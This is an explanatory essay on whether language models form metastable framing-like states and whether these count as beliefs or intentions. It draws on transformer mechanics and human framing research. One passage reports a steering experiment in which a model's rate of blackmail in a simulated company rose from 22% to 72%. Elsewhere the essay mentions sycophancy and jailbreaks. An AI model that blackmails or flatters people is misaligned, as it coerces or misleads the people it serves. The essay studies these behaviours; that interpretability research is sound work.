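# Framing-like states in language models, and whether they amount to beliefs or intentions

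## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. To make each prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which vary with the text it is processing. Some researchers argue that the activations settle into recurring configurations, or modes, and that a mode influences how the model answers many otherwise unrelated questions.

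A framing-like state is a mode that works like a frame in human thought. A frame is a temporary way of viewing a situation that determines what stands out and how much weight each thing gets, without asserting any fact. Someone viewing a house as a possible investment notices the roof and the rents in the street, but when looking for somewhere to live, the same person notices the light in the kitchen. Whether a model with such states also has beliefs or intentions is a separate question. A belief, roughly, is a state that represents something as true, responds to evidence and guides many kinds of action, though theories differ on which of these is essential. An intention is a commitment to a course of action that guides the choice of means and resists reconsideration.

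### The source and its standing

Stanislav Volokhovych (2026), in *Modern large language models*, proposes that large models may develop "metastable high-level representational modes that functionally resemble cognitive framing states". Metastable means lasting much longer than the system's ordinary changes, but not permanently. On his account, an ordinary passage of text can trigger such a mode, more through cadence, procedural language and an institutional tone than through particular safety-related words. The mode then persists through neutral turns of conversation and changes how cautious, decisive and even-handed later answers are. He suggests that shifts between modes may explain several familiar problems, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), excessive disclaimers, and the success of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). He writes, "The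 implication is not that language models possess beliefs, intentions, or consciousness."

This bold proposal has very little support. It appears in the description of a data archive that Volokhovych posted in successive versions in May and June 2026 on Zenodo, an open repository for research files. Zenodo does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of uploads; according to its help page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, that is the job of peer reviewers and expert communities. Volokhovych calls himself an amateur and not a machine-learning researcher, and he has asked people who know the field whether the effect is real or an artefact. In the description, he reports effects without giving their size and hedges many sentences with "may" or "appear".

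The versions also differ in how much they claim. In the notes to version 2 of *Modern large language models*, Volokhovych calls the release a raw intermediate archive and asks readers to treat the word "attractor", which remains in older file names, as historical naming. In mathematics, an attractor is a state or set of states that a changing system tends to return to after small disturbances. To show one in a model, a researcher would have to disturb the mode and watch it recover. Volokhovych no longer makes that formal claim, so the phrase "attractor regimes", which still appears in the abstracts of versions 2 and 3, should be read as a metaphor. Version 3 also adds a cleaner package of scripts and results for two families of open models.

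Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, have also looked for such states, which is one reason to examine Volokhovych's idea on its merits. They trained a system to compress a model's activations into a few coarse "macrostates", much as a physicist describes a gas by its temperature instead of tracking each molecule. They report that the macrostates stay consistent over time, give early warning of sycophancy and can be used to change the model's behaviour. Their work, also a preprint, supports the general idea of coarse internal states but leaves open whether any of them works like a frame.

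### Four claims in one

The proposal packs together four claims that need different evidence:

1. Existence: the model has modes, which recur and influence behaviour across different tasks.
2. Metastability: a mode, once a text has brought it about, outlasts the ordinary changes from one token or one turn to the next.
3. Framing role: the mode does what a frame does in a person.
4. No implication: none of this implies that the model has beliefs or intentions.

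The claims about how long modes last and what role they play depend on modes existing. If modes do exist, each of these claims can still fail separately. A mode might disappear after a single answer. Or it might last for twenty turns but change only how polite the answers are, which would make it a lasting style rather than a frame. The claim of no implication concerns only what follows from what, so it could be correct even if nobody ever found a mode. It would be false if the evidence that establishes the framing role were also enough to establish belief, which is possible on some theories of belief.

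Volokhovych's claim that "a framing state does not imply beliefs" means that someone could find the state and still not know whether the model believes anything. People easily misread this as the stronger claim that a framing state rules out beliefs, which is false as a general rule because humans have both. The visitor who sees the house as an investment, for example, also believes that it has three bedrooms. Human frames seem to depend on beliefs, since a change of frame gives new importance to things the person already takes to be true. Finding real frames in a model would therefore leave the question of belief open, and might even make belief somewhat more likely.

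Other researchers have phrased claims about internal states with the same care. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that one of their models has "functional emotions", a claim about the role these states play. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a philosophical examination of this and similar papers, quotes them as finding the phrase useful "regardless of whether [the model] possesses emotions in the way humans do".

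Researchers who study how context changes a model's answers use the word "belief" more freely. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes measuring such drift by comparing a model before and after a long conversation or a stretch of reading. The comparison covers both the position the model states when asked directly and what it does, such as a decision or tool use that would make sense only given some belief. Both measures are reasonable, but a change of frame could also change both. Someone who has come to see a house as an investment will give a different opinion of it and make a different offer, without changing what they take the facts to be. Therefore, neither the label "belief" in this literature nor Volokhovych's disclaimer refutes the other.

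### What a transformer computes, and what it keeps

Most modern language models use a design called the transformer. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an integer for each one. It turns each integer into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. The running sum is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the program converts it into a score for every possible next token.

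Information moves between tokens through attention. Every layer holds several attention heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position *i* is

output*ᵢ* = *W*_O · Σ*ⱼ* *Aᵢⱼ* · *W*_V · *xⱼ*

where *xⱼ* is the residual-stream vector at position *j*, *Aᵢⱼ* is the share that position *i* takes from position *j*, and the two matrices *W* hold numbers that training has fixed. In the models at issue a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The shares are not fixed in advance: the head computes them from the vectors themselves, so an earlier passage can change how much a later token takes from each part of the text. That is the most obvious place to look for something like a shift in what stands out.

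"Activation" is the general word for any of these intermediate results. *Beyond tokens* (2026) uses the narrower term "hidden state" only for the output of a complete layer, which is the residual stream at that depth. Volokhovych works mainly with hidden states, as do Ustaomeroglu and Qu. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it. Such information persists from layer to layer while the model processes one token, whereas a metastable mode has to persist from token to token and from turn to turn.

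The context is all the text the model has before it: instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) divides the model's work into prefill, in which it processes the prompt, and decoding, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. During both stages, the program stores two vectors per token in each attention layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. This store, called the KV cache, is separate from the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training and which stay the same from one conversation to the next.

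The cache looks like a private memory. It is large: for a model with 80 layers, 64 heads in each and 128 numbers per head, the formula in Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, comes to about 1.3 million numbers for every token. But Magarshak also sets out why it holds nothing beyond the text. With fixed weights and no randomness inside the computation, the cached values at position *i* are a function of the tokens up to that point:

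KV*ᵢ* = *F*(*t*₁, …, *tᵢ*)

This is a single-author preprint, but the result follows from the definition of the design and does not depend on any experiment. The program uses chance only to pick the next token from its scores, and that token then becomes part of the text. An operator who deletes the cache can get the same values back, apart from rounding, by running the same text through again, but if the text is deleted too, nothing of the conversation is left. Memory features that add text to the context do not change this.

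Some systems are designed to be exceptions. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes one that updates a separate learned vector after each interaction, so that a remark can affect later answers even after it has dropped out of the context. A mode could therefore outlast the text that produced it in such a system, but not in a standard transformer.

Modes may still be real, since a person's frame often comes from words too, and people don't consider it any less real. But this does affect what counts as evidence for modes. Magarshak argues that, for practically any set of trained weights, two different tokens in the same position produce different keys in the first layer. Two different prompts are therefore almost certain to produce different activations, so such a difference doesn't show that a mode exists. Supporting the existence claim requires a configuration that recurs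 when the wording changes and that affects behaviour.

Persistence also has an unusual meaning here. The stored values for past tokens never change when new tokens arrive, and each new token gets its own vectors. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) derives the first point from the rule that tokens draw only on what came before them. A mode that lasts is therefore a configuration that the model rebuilds at each token, partly from the old values. It could last because the new tokens carry it forward, or only because the passage that caused it is still in the context, and an experimenter has to distinguish between the two.

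### Functional resemblance

The claim about the framing role is that two states resemble each other functionally, meaning that they have similar causes and similar effects, whatever they are made of. A ribbon, a folded corner and the number an e-reader stores can all serve as bookmarks. Each is there because the reader stopped at a certain place, and each leads the reader to start again from there. The resemblance can also be partial. A page number on a slip of paper does the same job, but it fails if the reader switches to a different edition, whereas the e-reader's marker would still work because it is tied to the text itself. A claim that two things share a function should therefore specify which causes and effects they share, and be tested on cases where these might differ.

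*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) uses the functional level to describe a state's causal role, which researchers study by intervening on the state and tracing the effects. A description at this level leaves open whether any feeling or lasting character lies behind the state.

The dispute over Anthropic's "functional emotions" shows how such a claim fares when tested. Sofroniew and colleagues found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then steered the model by directly altering its activations while it worked. Strengthening the representation of "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, while steering the other way lowered it to 0%. This is strong evidence that the representations affect the model's behaviour. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg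 and Gross (2026) accept the finding but reject the label. They argue that emotions interpret a situation in light of its context and reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation for as long as the episode lasts. They see partial support for interpretation in the model but no reorganisation. They do not object to the model's lack of a body, since they count a crowd's fear as a real emotion, even though no single body has it, because the crowd's attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

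Their standard, which requires a full description of what the human state does and evidence for all of it, is also right for frames. A change in the answers alone is not enough. Their argument is weaker where they infer from the fixed structure of each pass through the network that a model undergoes no sustained shift in how it weighs incoming information. The order of operations is fixed, but the attention weights depend on the context, so whether such a shift occurs has to be measured. This matters more for frames than for emotions because a frame is mostly a shift in weighting.

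The tests therefore begin with what a frame does in human thought and how much a model's attention resembles human attention. They then cover whether a mode exists, how long it lasts, and how to tell a change of frame from a change of belief. Next come the evidence against belief and the question of who or what would hold one: the model, the single conversation, or the character the model presents. Intention comes last because it requires a commitment that neither a frame nor a belief provides.

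## What framing does in human thought, and how a frame differs from a belief

Several fields use the word "frame", but only some use it to mean a state of mind. In artificial intelligence, Marvin Minsky proposed in 1974 that people store what they know about familiar situations, such as a child's birthday party, as structures with slots for the expected details and default values for whatever they haven't yet observed. The linguist Charles Fillmore used the word for the background knowledge that a word calls up. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (Asghari and Nenno, 2025) cites his example of the verb "buy", which brings to mind a seller, goods, money and a place of exchange. Both kinds of frame are stores of knowledge that a person keeps for years, whether or not they are using them.

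In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman treats a frame as a person's working answer to the question of what is going on. A passer-by who sees two boys playing on the ground and thinks they are fighting has got a fact wrong. In political communication, framing is something a writer or speaker does to a text. Asghari and Nenno quote Robert Entman's definition of it as "selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient". For example, a defendant may call his trial a witch hunt while the prosecutor calls it the rule of law, each hoping to draw the public's attention to different parts of the same proceedings.

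The choice of meaning matters for the claim about language models. Frames in Minsky's or Goffman's sense include assumptions about how things are, so a model that had them would already be close to having beliefs. Entman locates framing in the text and leaves open what happens in the reader. The state Volokhovych proposes has to be in the reader, which here is the model, and can't change what the model assumes about the facts. The psychology of choice and some recent philosophy fit this best.

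### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) define a decision frame as the decision-maker's conception of the options, their outcomes and the probabilities that connect them. This conception depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the person's norms, habits and character.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment was a short classroom questionnaire for students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. A second group of 155 read the same story with the programs described differently. Under Program C, 400 people would die, and under Program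 D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although A and C are the same program. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment compares two groups and doesn't show that any individual student was inconsistent.

The explanation that Tversky and Kahneman offer, prospect theory, has two phases. In the first, people frame the problem, which includes settling on a reference point from which they count gains and losses. In the second they evaluate the options, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. A square root has this shape and is enough to show the effect, if we leave out the theory's separate adjustment of probabilities:

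- Counting lives saved: √200 ≈ 14.1 for the sure option, against ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 for the gamble.
- Counting deaths: −√400 = −20 for the sure option, against ⅔ × (−√600) ≈ −16.3 for the gamble.

The sure option comes out ahead in the first comparison and the gamble in the second, even though the number of people at risk and the probabilities are the same in both. The difference is the zero point, which moves from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies".

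The same paper contains a less famous pair of problems, both worded entirely as gains. One participant in ten played for real money. In the first problem, 85 people considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. They had to choose beforehand between a certain $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if they reached the second stage, and 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people saw the same prospects with the two stages combined, as a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people in the first group chose as if they had already reached the second stage, because their choice could not affect the first. They had just read that they would probably win nothing, but this had almost no weight in their choice.

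A recent study still found a framing effect on the disease problem, but a smaller one. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that a majority chose the sure option in both versions, 71% when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 55% when they were described as deaths. This 16-point gap can't be compared directly with the original 50-point gap, because participants read both versions one after the other and the figures cover only the 53% who passed a fairly hard comprehension question.

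### Taking up a perspective without agreeing to anything

Choice experiments record what people pick but reveal little about the state that leads them to pick it. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes that state in detail in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding* (2019). She uses "frame" for the slogan, metaphor or cartoon, and "perspective" for what it expresses. In her terms, a framing state in a model would correspond most closely to a perspective that someone has taken on for a while.

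For Camp, a perspective is an open-ended disposition to interpret things in a certain way, by noticing some features, connecting them and responding to them. Applying a perspective to a particular subject produces what she calls a characterization. Some features in a characterization are prominent, meaning that they are quick to notice and recall. Others are central, meaning that they explain many of the rest, so that the person would have to rethink a good deal if they gave one up. Suppose someone calls a new colleague a bulldozer, one of Camp's examples of a framing metaphor. People who have worked with the colleague for a month may start to notice how often she interrupts (prominence) and to trace her record of meeting deadlines to the same trait (centrality), though they already knew about both the interruptions and the deadlines. Camp adds that such changes are holistic, because a shift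 in one feature can tip many others into a new arrangement, as when the lines of an ambiguous drawing suddenly form a different figure.

According to Camp, a perspective is a tool for thinking and, unlike a belief, has no content that is true or false. A person can have one without attributing any particular feature to anything. She gives the examples of political liberalism and conservatism, neither of which has a doctrine that every adherent must accept.

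A frame also differs from a belief in that endorsing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for seeing something through it. People often catch themselves viewing someone through a stereotype they reject, and readers of fiction take on a narrator's outlook without thinking it correct. A student can also accept that a scientific diagram is the right way to picture a process and still fail to see the process that way. People can direct their attention and hope to start seeing something in a new way, but they cannot do so simply by deciding to.

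Camp's case is philosophical and relies more on examples like these than on experiments of her own. She and Flores later extended it in *That's All You Really Are*, which argues that frames explain how people think and act around social identity, in ways that cannot be reduced to belief. *What's in a perspective?* objects that Camp's account cannot analyse clashes between perspectives, and proposes an "agenda view" instead. But it too treats a perspective as something that guides people toward their beliefs, so the dispute does not affect the distinction between frames and beliefs.

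A more serious difficulty comes from Camp's own view that perspectives shape belief all the time. They influence which facts seem to need explaining, which reports a person dismisses as unreliable, and which concepts the person uses to form a judgement. Someone who keeps a perspective for long enough will end up with different beliefs from someone who doesn't, even if both started from the same information. Camp also thinks there is not always a principled answer to whether a person is only trying out a perspective or has adopted it. In a footnote, she leans toward a view of beliefs as standing commitments to treat the world as being a certain way, and allows that some of them may involve whole characterizations. On that view, a stable way of seeing men and women, for example, could itself count as a belief. The line between frame and belief is clearest for short-lived states, so any test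 should look for it early, before the frame has had time to produce new beliefs.

### Knowing that the two descriptions match

A sceptic could say that a missing belief explains the responses to the disease problem. The students who preferred Program A might have rejected Program C because they didn't realise the two were the same. Framing would then be a failure to notice an equivalence, and there would be no need to posit a separate kind of state.

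*Against extensionality* (Bermúdez, 2022) discusses cases that this explanation cannot account for. Bermúdez argues against a principle that almost all decision theorists accept, that the way someone describes an outcome should not affect how they value it. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the king can bring his becalmed fleet to Troy only by sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia. He prefers the sacrifice to failing his ships and people when it is described as "following Artemis's will", but prefers failing them when it is described as "murdering his daughter". He knows that both descriptions are of the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and argues that they can be rational. People see reasons only under one framing or another, so a person who wants to do justice to a complicated decision has to look at it under several.

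Besides the fictional case of Agamemnon, Bermúdez draws on experiments about self-control. In a 1975 experiment by Mischel and Baker, young children could have a small treat at once or wait for a bigger one. Children prompted to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds waited 13 minutes on average, while those prompted to think of them as yummy and chewy waited 5. The two groups do not seem to have held different beliefs about marshmallows. In a later study, adults choosing between $5 today and $10 in a month were more patient when each option also stated that they would get $0 on the other date, although the shorter wording already implied this.

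McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic to Bermúdez but point out that the theory of rational choice between conflicting values is unsettled, and that he does not explain simple problems like the disease problem in this way. Bermúdez's examples are still useful for comparing framing with belief, even if Agamemnon is irrational, because they show preference changing while the relevant belief stays the same.

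McKenzie and colleagues also give an example that can be turned into a compact statement of the difference. Someone is choosing between two items, each with a score on two attributes, and cares about the first attribute somewhere between two and three times as much as about the second, with no more exact figure than that. Writing *x* and *y* for the scores and *w* for the weight of the first attribute, the value of an item is

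value = *w* · *x* + *y*

At *w* = 2.2, an item with scores (5, 5) is worth 16 and one with scores (4, 7.5) is worth 16.3. At *w* = 2.8 they are worth 19 and 18.7, so the order reverses. A framing that makes the first attribute stand out could move the person's *w* from one end of the range to the other. A change of frame changes *w*, while a change of belief about the items changes *x* or *y*. Either can reverse the choice, so an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which has changed.

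### When the wording is evidence

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can give a reader different information, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. This is the main objection to attributing framing effects to frames. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full a moment ago, so a listener who hears those words learns something about the cup's past as well as how much water it holds. The choice of words can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people acting as research managers gave a bigger budget to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a team to a manager, they described a strong team by its successes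 more often than they did a weak one. A manager who reads the wording as a recommendation is therefore using real information about the team.

On this account, the wording affects people's judgments by changing what they believe. The listener hears "85% survive", infers that the treatment does better than the usual one, and so rates it higher. In the formula above, the wording has changed *x* and left *w* alone. One experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe comes close to showing this directly. People were asked a factual question, how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, and they rated beef labelled "85% lean" as leaner than beef labelled "15% fat". Leong (2017) compares the leakage account with two rivals. In one, the word "lean" has pleasant associations, and in the other, it makes people retrieve favourable evidence first and so retrieve more of it.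 Unlike the leakage account, both rivals describe something like a frame.

Recent experiments partly support the leakage account. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. They tested the prediction that, if people treat wording as a signal, the framing effect should shrink when the signal is worthless. The effect shrank consistently when the speaker and listener were competitors, which gave the listener reason to distrust the choice of words. It shrank only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the words. This second result is hard to explain on the leakage account, because wording that the speaker had little control over should convey little information.

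Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which state an equality but treat boys as the standard. Across two experiments with 1,593 people, participants who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to judge the second-named group the more able. But some people noticed the implication and rejected it. In the first experiment, participants pointed to the part of the text that had influenced them most. Among those who did not point to a sentence of this kind, 77% judged boys the more able when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did, the figures were 51% and 29%. The second experiment used groups without a stereotype about maths, and this awareness no longer weakened the effect. People seem to discount the implication when they have a reason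 to reject it and otherwise accept it, as one would expect them to do with testimony.

The disease problem is harder to explain by leakage. A leakage account has to show both that certain circumstances lead speakers to choose a wording and that those circumstances justify the listener's response. McKenzie and colleagues, two of whom first proposed leakage, say that nobody has yet shown both for choices involving risk. Each version of the disease problem describes both programs positively or both negatively, so it isn't clear how a listener could take the wording as a recommendation of one over the other.

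Other researchers locate the difference in what the sentences mean. Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when he completed the description by adding that 400 people would not be saved. On either view, the two groups were considering different facts. The evidence is divided. DeKay's 2026 replication and extension, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, contradicts Kühberger's result. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt the "at least" reading, because the effect occurs with monetary gambles too, where that reading is implausible.

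Leakage probably explains a good part of the framing effect when people rate a single thing, such as a treatment or a packet of beef, and less of it when they make risky choices. A test for frames therefore needs descriptions that are logically equivalent and whose wording also carries the same implications. An experimenter could, for instance, tell participants that a coin toss picked the wording and see how much of the effect remains.

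### How long a set lasts

None of these experiments measured how long a frame persists. Tversky and Kahneman recorded one choice, right after people read the problem. In a later passage that McKenzie and colleagues quote, they wrote that the effect survives when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. They added that even after rereading the problems, people still want to avoid risk in one version and take it in the other, but they gave no data for this. If it is right, the frame in the disease problem changes as soon as people read the other version, so it is not metastable.

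Better evidence for persistence comes from research on task sets. A task set is a state of readiness for one task, including what to look at, which rule to apply and which response goes with which answer. In 1995, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed people a letter and a digit side by side. On some trials, people had to say whether the digit was odd or even, and on others whether the letter was a consonant or a vowel. The task changed on every second trial, and the position of the pair on the screen showed which task was due. People were still slower and made more mistakes when the task changed. Lengthening the pause before the next pair to about 0.6 seconds reduced this switch cost, but a pause of 1.2 seconds reduced it no further. Psychologists call the substantial cost that remained the residual switch cost.

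The participants knew which task was next and had time to prepare, so the slowing that remained, called the residual cost, came from something other than their beliefs about the task.

Researchers disagree about what causes this delay in switching tasks. Rogers and Monsell thought that people cannot finish preparing until the next item appears. Allport, Styles and Hsieh had argued in 1994 that the old task set lingers and interferes. They could point to the fact that switching to reading a colour word slows people more than switching to naming the colour of its ink, even though reading is easier. This makes sense if naming the ink takes a strong task set, which then takes time to fade. The delay is a case of persistence only if Allport and his colleagues are right. Even then, the persistence is brief. When Rogers and Monsell used longer runs of each task, the delay fell almost entirely on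 the first trial of a run.

In 1942, Abraham Luchins reported a longer-lasting effect, which he called *Einstellung*, the German word for a mental set. He gave people arithmetic puzzles about measuring out water with three jars. In one, they had to obtain 100 units using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several puzzles with the same solution, he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. The practised method works here too, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had done the practice puzzles used the long method, while people who had not done them nearly always found the short one. He then gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 and asked for 25, for which the long method fails but 28 − 3 works. Many of the practised group could not solve it. Luchins had some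 participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later puzzles, which reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Belief alone does not explain this. Five or six successes with a method are good evidence that it will work again, which would explain why people tried the long method first, but not why they failed to find a one-step subtraction after that method had failed. A 2008 study of chess players by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet shows this more clearly. Strong players found a familiar way to win and then looked for a quicker one, which existed. They said they were searching the whole board, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. In a position where the familiar solution did not work, players found the quicker one. The first idea had changed where they looked without their knowing it, even though they were trying to find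 a different solution.

### A checklist

Six features can be drawn from this literature, and they give the claim about language models something definite to meet.

1. Context induces the frame. A description, a metaphor or a run of similar puzzles brings it about.
2. It persists for a time after whatever induced it. How long varies enormously, from a second or so for a task set to a whole series of puzzles for *Einstellung*.
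3. It changes what stands out and how much each thing counts while the facts stay the same, including any facts that the choice of words implies.
4. It carries over to tasks other than the one that induced it.
5. The person can drop it without new evidence. Someone who rereads the disease problem in the other wording, or puts down a novel, has learned nothing that refutes the earlier view.
6. The person can adopt it without assenting to anything, as readers do with a narrator's outlook.

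Beliefs also meet the first, second and fourth of these conditions. A newspaper report, for example, can induce a belief that lasts and affects many kinds of decisions. Showing that a model meets only those three conditions would therefore not distinguish a frame from a belief, so the other three are needed to distinguish the two. The third is the hardest to establish, as forty years of argument over the disease problem show.

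The fourth feature has the weakest evidence in people. Luchins's participants carried their method only from one water-jar puzzle to the next, and Camp's claim that a perspective extends to indefinitely many subjects is philosophical. No single experiment described here shows all six features in the same people. The list draws on separate lines of research, on the assumption that they concern one kind of state. If that assumption is wrong, a mode in a model might closely resemble a task set while having little in common with a perspective.

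The checklist separates frames from beliefs better than it separates them from moods. An anxious mood can come from the situation, outlast it, give more weight to dangers, spread to unrelated decisions and lift for no reason, and a person can be in one without assenting to anything. But a mood lacks the structure that Camp describes, in which one feature comes to explain another. A mode that made a model more cautious about everything would look more like a mood. To look like a frame, it would have to change which considerations the model treats as relevant to which others.

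## How far attention in a language model resembles human attention

Frames influence people largely by directing their attention. Transformers also have a mechanism called attention, but engineers chose the name by analogy, so the shared name does not show that a framing phrase affects a model as it affects a person. How good the analogy is depends on what attention does in models and in people.

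### What attention does in people

People need attention because they can fully process only a little of what reaches their eyes and ears. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite typical estimates that working memory has three or four slots, and add that attending to one thing can delay the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds.

In 1995, the neuroscientists Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed an account of what gets into this limited space, called biased competition. Objects in view compete for the response of the same brain cells, and one object gains at the expense of the others. It may win because it is conspicuous or because it matches what the person is looking for. Some of their evidence came from recordings Moran and Desimone had made in the visual cortex of monkeys. Two bars appeared in the part of the scene that a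 single cell responded to. The first was of a kind that excited the cell, and the second was of a kind that hardly affected it. The cell fired strongly when the monkey attended to the first bar and much less when the monkey attended to the second, although both bars stayed on the screen.

The best-known demonstration in people is a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. Observers watched a film of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black, and counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a black gorilla suit walked among the players. Of the 192 observers, 46% did not notice this person. In the gorilla version, 58% of those counting the black team's passes noticed the gorilla, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's, so attending to black shirts made an unexpected black figure easier to see.

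Attention also makes information available for other uses. According to the global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, the brain broadcasts a selected piece of information to many specialised processes at once, so the person can talk about it, reason with it and act on it. The observers who missed the gorilla could not report it or use it deliberately.

### How a transformer weights earlier words

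An attention head works out how much to take from each word by comparing vectors. It multiplies the vector at the current position by one learned matrix to get a query, and the vector at every position it can draw on by another to get a key. The score of position *j* is

*sᵢⱼ* = (*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) / √*d*

where *d* is the number of entries in each of the two vectors. The score is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. The head then converts the scores into the shares *Aᵢⱼ*, which add up to one:

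*Aᵢⱼ* = exp(*sᵢⱼ*) / Σ*ₘ* exp(*sᵢₘ*)

Suppose a description of a house contains the words "rents", "roof" and "kitchen", and that after the phrase "as an investment" they have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the phrase "as a home" reverses the scores, the shares become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Suppose also that the head passes on a single number from each word: +1 for high rents, 0 for an average roof and −1 for a dark kitchen. Its output is then 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58 with the first phrase and −0.58 with the second. Changing the phrase changes the weight given to each fact without changing the facts, which is how a frame should work.

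In a real model, the effect of a framing phrase depends on whether it comes before or after the description. If it comes before, the vectors for "rents" and "kitchen" may contain information from it, so the phrase can change what the head passes on as well as the attention weights. If it comes after, the stored keys and values for the description are the same whichever phrase follows, so the phrase can act only through later queries and its own vectors. An experimenter who wants to know whether a framing phrase changes the weights should therefore put the description first.

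### Competition without a bottleneck

Words compete within a single head because the shares add up to one. A fourth word with a score of 2 would cut the share of "rents" from 0.67 to 0.40. But GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in all, and each computes its own shares. A word with a small share in one head can have a large share in another, and the residual stream collects the output of both. The design therefore doesn't force all the information through a channel that holds three or four items.

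A language model can also access earlier input much more easily than a person can. People forget most of what they do not attend to, whereas the model's cache keeps the keys and values of every earlier token. Dehaene and Naccache point out that attention can reach all of these tokens equally, however far back they are in the text.

Goals also guide attention differently in a model, although the result may be similar. In biased competition, a person keeps the goal in mind while looking at the scene. A model's instruction is part of its text and affects later processing as any other text does, by changing the queries and vectors that follow. A functional comparison depends on whether changing the instruction changes which information the model uses. Checking the attention weights may not settle this, because researchers have argued for years about how to interpret them.

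### What attention weights can explain

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of how much each word mattered, and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had constructed these alternative weights separately for each input, which is much easier than training a model to produce them. They also argued that one explanation is not wrong just because another exists. Both papers studied fairly small networks with a single layer of attention, so large transformers raise further problems.

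One of these is visible in the formula, where a word's contribution is its share multiplied by what the head passes on from it. In the house example, if "rents" passed on only 0.1 instead of 1, its contribution would be 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07. The kitchen, with a share of 0.09, would contribute −0.09 and outweigh it. Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens in the model BERT, which gives large shares to punctuation and separator tokens whose vectors are so small that they add very little. Many models also give a large share to the first token of a text, whatever it is.

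The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's answers was never clearly settled, partly because the two sides expected different things of an explanation. The weights are good evidence of where a head takes information from, but only an intervention can show whether that information affected the answer. A researcher who finds that a framing phrase shifts the weights has reason to look for a change in which information influences the answer, but still has to show that the shift changes the answer.

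### Looking for selection in the residual stream

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for selection in the contents of the residual stream instead. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether the model has a small set of representations that it can report and whether it also uses them for reasoning, as workspace theory would suggest.

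To find the reportable representations, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It calculates how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would alter the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for all *t′* ≥ *t*

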